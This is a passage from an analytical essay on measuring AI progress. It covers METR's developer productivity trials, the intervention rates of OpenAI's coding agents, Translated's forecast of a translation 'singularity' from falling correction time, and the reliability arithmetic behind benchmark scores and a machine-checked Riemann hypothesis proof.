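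Newer models still fall short of expert standards in some kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

METR did not time repairs in either of its reviews. Maintainers in the second one recorded how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves. If they had also fixed the rejected solutions and timed the work, METR could have compared repair times for AI and human work under the same standard. The human solutions would have needed some repair too, just as post-editors in the Czech experiment changed a finished human translation.

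### METR's productivity trials

A randomised trial can measure the whole job, including time spent writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

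Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at the time, so a slowdown on tasks of roughly that length was surprising. METR suspected that part of the explanation was work that passed automatic tests but still needed repair. The earlier repair study took its 18 tasks from this trial, which allows a rough comparison. A 78-minute task slowed by 19% would take about 93 minutes. If repair took 42 minutes, as METR estimated, that would leave 51 minutes for everything else, including writing instructions and abandoned attempts.

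That comparison is only rough, because developers in the trial chose when to use AI rather than just receiving finished submissions. But it suggests that an estimate of repair time alone can leave out more than half of the work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

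METR considers these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some people refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 hours each without it. Doing all ten takes 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

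METR therefore thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. The results may become less reliable as AI improves, because people will become less willing to work without it. Developers' refusals to work without AI are evidence that they value and trust it, but they don't show how much time it saves, because developers' own estimates of that time have been quite unreliable in the past.

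Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time per task hard to define. Suppose a developer starts three agents together, moves between them for an hour, and has three finished tasks at the end. Each task was open for 60 minutes, so the task times add up to 180 minutes for one hour of work. The developer spent an average of 20 minutes on each task, but finding the actual split would require a record of every switch. Even with that record, it would be unclear which task the time spent switching should count toward.

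Timing each sentence works in translation because an editor usually has only one sentence open at a time. A developer running several agents at once can finish far more work in a day even though each task takes longer from start to finish. Average elapsed time per task would then show a decline in productivity.

Some developers also told METR that they wrote different amounts of documentation or tests when AI was available, or chose different kinds of task, so comparing the times means comparing different products. A trial could avoid much of this problem by assigning everyone the same tasks, or by randomly choosing which developers may use AI for a whole period and measuring what each one finishes. METR is considering both designs, but notes that the second would need more developers to detect an effect and would make it even harder to recruit those who refuse to work without AI.

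### How often people step in

A company can avoid timing the work by counting how often people have to step in. OpenAI does this for the coding agents its own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long OpenAI estimates they would take a person. The last two rows below are horizons calculated from those shares, using the same type of curve as METR:

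| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The share of tasks finished without help doubled for the shorter group and almost tripled for the longer one. But the 80% horizon hardly changed, because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon estimate is very uncertain because it is extrapolated far outside the task lengths in the two groups. It roughly agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which gives ratios that imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

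Naam compares OpenAI's figure with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long and was reconstructed from models' general benchmark scores. Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about AI's current abilities. The gap is much smaller at 50% success, where METR's horizon of a working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above. The two kinds of horizon also measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while OpenAI's researchers assign whatever they need done, and an agent that asks one useful question may no longer count as working without intervention.

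Results also vary greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring the training of new models but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, just as average TTE depends on the mix of texts.

Intervention rates also need a clear denominator. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention over the previous six months. The table, by contrast, gives shares of all tasks, including failures. If agents finish 35 of 100 tasks alone, finish 40 with help and fail at 25, the share finished without help is 35% of all tasks but 47% of successful ones. A company that gave up on difficult tasks sooner would raise the 47% figure and leave the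 35% figure unchanged.

A bigger difficulty is that stepping in is the user's decision. Suppose an agent would get 60 of 100 tasks right if left alone, and two researchers supervise it differently:

| | Watchful researcher | Hands-off researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the researcher steps in | 55 | 10 |
| Tasks left alone that turn out right | 40 | 60 |
| Tasks left alone that turn out wrong | 5 | 30 |
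| Apparent success without help, if nobody notices the wrong ones | 45% | 90% |

The watchful researcher steps in on 20 tasks the agent would have got right anyway, which makes the agent look worse than it is. The hands-off researcher accepts 30 wrong results. Even if someone later finds every mistake, the agent completes 40% of tasks without help under the watchful researcher and 60% under the hands-off one.

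Workflow also affects the intervention rate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers often run agents in concurrent sessions. A person supervising four agents has less chance to interrupt any one of them and may only look at the finished result. The same report found that agents were taking on more complex tasks, which would raise the intervention rate. More trust in the agents and more parallel work would lower it.

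The rise from 23% to 46% between March and October probably reflects better agents, since it is large and happened within seven months, but intervention rates alone can't show how much of it comes from greater ability. OpenAI, which published the October figures in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), could test this by having researchers who had not assigned the tasks check a random sample of results from tasks that nobody had interrupted. If the share of correct results stayed the same while interventions fell, greater ability would be a much more likely cause than greater trust.

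## Forecasting capability from falling correction time

Translated's forecast extends the decline in correction time until it reaches 1 second per word, which the company associates with checking a translation that needs no edits. Average time to edit (TTE) fell from 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 in 2022. The forecast date depends on the shape of the curve, which two points can't determine.

### Three curves through the same two points

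Translated drew a straight line, which loses the same number of seconds every year:

$$\frac{3.5-2}{7}\approx 0.214\text{ seconds a year},\qquad \frac{2-1}{0.214}\approx 4.7\text{ more years}$$

That puts the singularity at about 2027, and MultiLingual gave the company's projection as 2027 or 2028. (The magazine also put the decline at "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year". That is about half the rate in the company's own figures, and would have pushed the date into the early 2030s.)

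TTE could instead fall by the same percentage every year. Going from 3.5 to 2 seconds in seven years is a fall of 7.7% a year, and halving the time again at that rate would take until about 2031:

$$\frac{\ln(3.5/2)}{7}\approx 0.080,\qquad \frac{\ln(2/1)}{0.080}\approx 8.7\text{ more years}$$

The third curve allows for reading time. If nobody can check a word in less than about a second, only the time above 1 second can shrink, and that part fell from 2.5 seconds to 1. On this curve TTE never quite reaches 1 second, and comes within a tenth of a second of it only in about 2040:

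$$\frac{\ln(2.5/1)}{7}\approx 0.131,\qquad \frac{\ln(1/0.1)}{0.131}\approx 17.6\text{ more years}$$

| Curve | TTE in 2018 | TTE in 2026 | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of seconds each year | 2.86 | 1.14 | About 2027 |
| Same percentage each year | 2.75 | 1.45 | About 2031 |
| Decay towards 1 second | 2.69 | 1.59 | Within 0.1 second in about 2040 |

Translated has far more than two data points, and the full series rules out many curves that fit the endpoints. Between 2015 and 2022 the three curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart. An average over millions of sentences has much less random error than that, so the company could probably tell the curves apart. Its description of the trend as "surprisingly linear" is therefore evidence for the straight line, but a modest change in the mix of texts could also bend the series by 0.17 seconds. The one intermediate figure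 in MultiLingual's report, about 3 seconds in 2017, barely helps outsiders distinguish the curves, because all three pass close to it.

The trend can't stay linear indefinitely, because it would reach zero in 2031 and translators need time to read the text they correct. The date of parity also depends on the target chosen. If checking a colleague's real work takes 1.5 seconds per word, the same line had already reached parity in 2024.

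Translated explained the straight line by arguing that each further unit of progress needs exponentially more resources, and that the industry supplies exponentially more. If TTE follows $T=a-b\ln R$ and resources $R$ grow as $e^{gt}$, then $T$ falls by $bg$ every year. The company cited computing power that doubles every two years and a 44-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2019. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of about 2.4-fold growth a year, or roughly 500-fold over seven years. On that estimate, each tenfold increase would have cut TTE by about 0.56 seconds, and removing the last second would take about 63 times the resources of 2022.

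This reasonably explains why the line was straight, but it supports extending the line only while resources keep growing at that pace and keep producing the same improvement. Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* argued at the time that they would not, and that progress would slow. The company had fine-tuned two translation models, and the one with 4.7 billion parameters scored only 0.60 on an automatic quality measure, against 0.49 for the one with 7.6 million. Rising costs don't by themselves slow progress, because spending can rise as fast. Logrus Global also called the slowdown certain, just after saying that the same graph fits many different curves. It does seem to have been right that progress would slow.

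### The forecast at the end of 2026

In December 2025, Translated's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, gave a talk on correction time at a conference in Paris. According to *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, an account by Scaleway, the cloud company that hosted the event, Trombetti showed that the long decline in correction time had flattened and that progress in machine translation had slowed for the first time since 2010. The projected date of the singularity had moved to the early 2030s. Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025) also describes recent improvements as slowing, even as models grow larger and more expensive.

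Neither account gives a figure in seconds, so it's unclear which of the two bending curves fits better. Reaching 1 second by the new date of 2032, instead of 2027, would require an average fall of 0.1 seconds a year from 2022, about half the earlier pace. The original forecast has about a year left, but according to the company it will almost certainly fail.

The expected date had also moved in the other direction. In January 2023 it was about five years away, but in November 2024 Translated expected to reach "language singularity" in 2025. Thirteen months later, the date was at least five years further off. These shifts are partly due to a change of measure, since the 2025 date was based on error counts and rankings. But if the trend had been as regular as the 2022 chart suggested, such large revisions should not have been necessary.

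Trombetti attributes the slowdown to the design of today's language models, which write one small piece of text at a time, and says that neither data nor computing power is the bottleneck. Translated is developing a different kind of model, called DVPS, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Other evidence on whether translation quality had stalled is mixed. In October 2025 Intento, a translation technology company, reported that human evaluators often couldn't tell AI translations from human ones. And in July 2026, Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) announced the largest gain in quality between any two generations of its Lara model, according to blind human evaluations. (Lara 3 is the third generation, so the record is the larger of two gains.)

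If drafts were still improving while correction time stood still, something other than the drafts was holding correction time up.

### What else moves correction time, and which way

| Change | Recorded time | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy texts stop going to human editors | Rises | Slower than it is |
| Editors gain practice, or their software improves | Falls | Faster |
| Beginners replace experienced editors | Probably rises | Slower |
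| Editors notice a smaller share of errors | Falls | Faster |
| Customers demand a higher standard | Rises | Slower |
| Customers accept a lower standard | Falls | Faster |
| Pay or targets reward speed more strongly | Falls | Faster |

The first of these has become more likely as machine translation has improved. DeepL, a translation company, sells software that automatically assesses translations and sends them to a human reviewer only when necessary. DeepL also tells customers that they can publish some translations immediately. The texts that skip review are mostly the ones the machine translates best, and these used to lower the average correction time.

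The same software takes reviewers directly to the passages that need review, so the time per word depends on which words a company counts. Suppose a reviewer spends 400 seconds on 100 flagged words in a 1,000-word document. The reviewer spends 4 seconds per flagged word, but only 0.4 seconds per word of the whole document, well below the supposed floor of 1 second. A company that adopted this software and switched from counting flagged words to counting all words could therefore appear to have reached the singularity even if its AI's output had not improved.

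Editors change over time, as does the software. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, compared students' times at the beginning and end of their training. Those translating were almost 8 minutes faster at the end, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Practice on the job could keep making editors faster for years, though turnover counteracts this.

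A falling detection rate can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose editors spent 1 of the 2 seconds per word in 2022 reading and the other dealing with errors. If they went from catching 90% of errors to 60%, and the time spent on errors shrank in proportion, TTE would fall to 1.67 seconds. That drop equals about a year and a half of progress on the straight line.

The standard for finished text can fall or rise. A customer who only needs the gist will pay for lighter editing, which takes less time. But better drafts also make a higher standard affordable. Translated expected that, as drafts improved, its double review could reduce the errors left in finished text from 10 per thousand words to 2 on the same budget. If customers choose that option, the drafts and the finished text both improve, but the editing hours don't change. MultiLingual reported a similar hope that translators with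 fewer errors to fix would catch problems they used to miss. The standard can also become more specific, and a draft that was acceptable before the client specified terminology may then need a lot of work. In Intento's tests, ordinary systems averaged 10 to 15 errors per text, while systems built around a client's stated requirements made 0 to 2.

Pay is the least studied of these influences on correction time, and possibly an important one. Translated pays by the word, including words that the machine has already translated, so a faster editor earns more per hour. A payment of $r$ dollars per word gives an hourly income of $I$ only if the time per word is

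$$T=\frac{3600\,r}{I}$$

At 10 cents a word, an editor who wants to earn $100 an hour has 3.6 seconds for each word. If the rate drops to 8 cents, the editor has 2.9 seconds to earn the same income, whatever the quality of the drafts. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) reports that post-editing now pays 50–70% of what human translation used to. The prices it gives, 5 to 15 cents a word against 15 to 30, suggest an even deeper cut. The item is brief and rates surely vary, but a cut that large would put real pressure on editors to work faster. Translated says that its own translators' pay rose by 25% on average, so the pressure may have been weaker there.

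Targets could have a similar effect. Translated tracks TTE as an operating target. Agencies that see TTE fall may pay less per word for the next job, which would push TTE down further.

The effect on the trend depends on which of these factors changed and when. The most plausible guess is that practice and better software exaggerated the decline before 2022, and that higher standards and the loss of easy work from the queue have exaggerated the flattening since. Translated could check both guesses against its own records.

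### A rising average from an improving machine

A change in the mix of texts can turn the curve upward as well as flatten it. Suppose an agency handles 800,000 words of product descriptions and 200,000 words of contracts a year. Its engine then improves until drafts of both kinds take 25% less time to correct. The product descriptions are now so good that the agency publishes 750,000 words of them without review.

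| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, seconds per word | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Contracts, seconds per word | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Words of product descriptions that people edit | 800,000 | 50,000 |
| Words of contracts that people edit | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Average over all edited words | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Total editing time | 667 hours | 188 hours |

The average rises by an eighth:

$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times 4=2.4\qquad\qquad 0.2\times 1.5+0.8\times 3=2.7$$

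The engine improved on every kind of text and the agency needs 72% less of its editors' time, yet someone extending this trend would conclude that the singularity was getting further away. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The usual remedy is to hold the mix fixed. With the original shares of 80% and 20%, the later average is $0.8\times 1.5+0.2\times 3=1.8$ seconds, which shows the full 25% improvement. But the agency would have to keep sending a random sample of product descriptions to editors, because the 50,000 words it still reviews probably come from the awkward descriptions.

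Dividing total editing time by all the words published would also show an improvement, from 2.4 seconds per word to about 0.7. This is a good measure of labour saved but a much worse measure of quality, because it counts unread translations as perfect. The figure would fall to zero if the agency stopped editing, even if the translations were no better.

### From translation to general capability

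Translated also makes a larger claim, separate from these problems of measuring translation quality, that progress in translation shows progress towards general intelligence. Its reason is that translation needs an accurate model of reality, "more so than any other narrow AI".

The argument has some force. To translate "The piano would not go through the door because it was too narrow" into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" means the piano, which is masculine, or the door, which is feminine. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the translator has to know that a narrow door can stop a piano. If the sentence had ended with "too wide", "it" would have meant the piano, and the French pronoun would have changed. Texts contain an unlimited number of such problems, which require knowledge of subjects such as law, cookery, physics and family relations. A system that never got any of them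 wrong would need a great deal of knowledge about the world.

Another argument comes from the history of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Next Web noted that researchers used it for translation before OpenAI used it for its GPT systems. Trombetti concludes that machine translation is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI".

But the first argument is about perfect translation of everything. Average correction time on commercial jobs can fall a lot through better terminology, smoother style and fewer formatting errors, none of which needs much of a model of reality. And the transformer's spread from translation to other tasks is a single example, which is weak evidence that translation will keep leading.

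A lot of data suggests that language-model abilities rise together. *One Capability or Many?* used leaderboard scores collected in July 2026 for 96 model configurations with results on all twelve of its benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicts its benchmark scores well.

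A model that is good at one thing is usually good at others, which is the best evidence for Translated's larger claim, though it should be discounted somewhat. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so release date alone produces much of the correlation. When *One Capability or Many?* removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Several factors also predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one factor did, though only with some statistical methods. None of the twelve benchmarks tests translation.

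Other studies find some abilities that are barely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of the paper's correlations are based on very few models. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models on a range of cognitive functions and found correlations from −0.70 to 0.91. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of 56 academic subjects and measured how far each one departed from general ability, on a scale from 0 (no departure) to 1 (no relationship). The median was 0.106. College mathematics departed most, at 0.749, and ranking models by general ability only roughly predicted their order in that subject (a rank correlation of 0.44).

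*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a 2025 analysis that found that Anthropic's Claude models were typically strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Later models may have different strengths.

The evidence on whether translation quality predicts other abilities is mixed. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) reports very high correlations between the two. For Microsoft's Phi-4, translation quality had a correlation of 0.94 with reading comprehension across 115 languages. But this compares languages within one model. A model trained on a lot of German and little Lao will both translate and read German better. That doesn't show that a model that translates better than other models also reasons better.

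*PluraMath* (2026) comes closer to that question. In a subset of its models, translation quality had a correlation of 0.45 with accuracy in mathematics, so each accounts for about 20% of the variation in the other. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between scores on translated and English competition mathematics, and warns that gains on the translated problems may reflect better reasoning without better command of the languages.

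Much of the recent progress in mathematics has come from models that reason at length before answering, so it matters whether this helps translation too. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on nine language pairs and found almost no benefit from reasoning, except in one model's translation into Farsi. Newer models seem to benefit more. In *M-GATE* (2026), reasoning improved translation for most of the 27 configurations tested, and Translated says that Lara's reasoning mode cuts errors nearly in half. Yet reasoning made some of the models in *M-GATE* worse at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, even as it improved their translations.

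Specialised systems weaken the link further. Translated built Lara 3 specifically for translation, so its narrow win over the general models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol does not imply that it is better at programming or mathematics. If translators' correction times fell after they switched from a general model to Lara, that would show that Translated had trained a good translation system.

The most direct way to test correction time as a forecasting tool is to compare its trend with later progress in AI. According to Cotra, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Trombetti's curve flattened over the last part of that period, so a forecast based on correction time in December 2025 would have been for a slow 2026, which would have been badly wrong. This one failure doesn't prove that correction time and AI capability are unrelated, since the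 flattening may be partly an artefact of the queue, but it does make correction time a poor basis for predicting when general intelligence will arrive.

### Peak ability and reliability

Trombetti also argues that translation is an unusually strict test because its errors are obvious: "if you hallucinate in translation, you make everyone laugh." Some errors are obvious, such as the wrong animal on a menu, but a missing "not" in a fluent sentence is easy to overlook. In QE4PE, professional translators left more than half of the planted critical errors uncorrected when nobody highlighted them.

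Even with perfect editors, average correction time is a poor guide to a system's best or worst performance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two. They had 18 models repeatedly attempt 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

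The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They succeeded on every question family when one success in four was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants. The gap between these last two scores is the useful finding, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points among all 18 models. The questions overstate how often models fail at simple things in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the remaining errors were in visual perception, which matters little for translating a contract.

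Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between being right at least once and being right every time. If a system is right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it is right at least once in four attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^4$ and all four times with probability $p^4$. At $p=0.97$, these probabilities are nearly 100% and 89%.

The same arithmetic applies to documents. If 97% of a system's sentences are flawless, a 20-sentence contract has only a 54% chance of containing no error, because $0.97^{20}\approx 0.54$. At 99.9%, the chance is 98%. This improvement barely changes the average correction time. Suppose that checking takes 1 second per word and that correcting a faulty sentence adds 3 seconds per word. The average then falls from 1.09 seconds to 1.003, and both systems would be at the singularity on Translated's chart, even though the improvement determines whether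 somebody still has to read the contract.

### Work beyond the corrector's competence

Correction time depends on the editor's ability to tell what is wrong. In 2024, Translated already described Lara as consistently making fewer errors than the median professional translator. A median professional who edits such a draft may accept sentences they couldn't have written, spend a long time working out that an unfamiliar phrase is right, or replace it with something worse. The same draft would have a short recorded time in the first case and a long one in the other two. Merali's consultants may have had this problem, since their finished work was worse than what the strongest models produced alone.

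A company can respond by using only its best editors, but that only postpones the problem. By Translated's definition, the measure also can't track progress beyond parity with a human colleague. A system that translated better than anyone alive would still take about a second per word to check, so TTE couldn't show how much better it was.

In mathematics, AI has already produced work that nobody could check by reading it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading a line a second,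 eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how Alpöge's proof was certified in one day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. People had to judge only whether the short statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and computers checked the proof itself.

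Nobody corrected any of the proof's 17 million lines. A metric like TTE would divide a few people's working hours by that number and give a figure close to zero, but it would do the same for a trivial proof of the same length. The figure would reflect how well Lean's users have automated their checks, not how hard the theorem was.

Edit distance does even worse, because it gives a high error rate to an original proof that was already correct. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. If we treat that version as the corrected text and count lines instead of words, the original would need at least 16.9 million deletions, an HTER of over 22,000%.

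People are still spending a great deal of time on the proof, but the time goes into understanding it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, the guide had reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but had not yet proved any of them outright itself.
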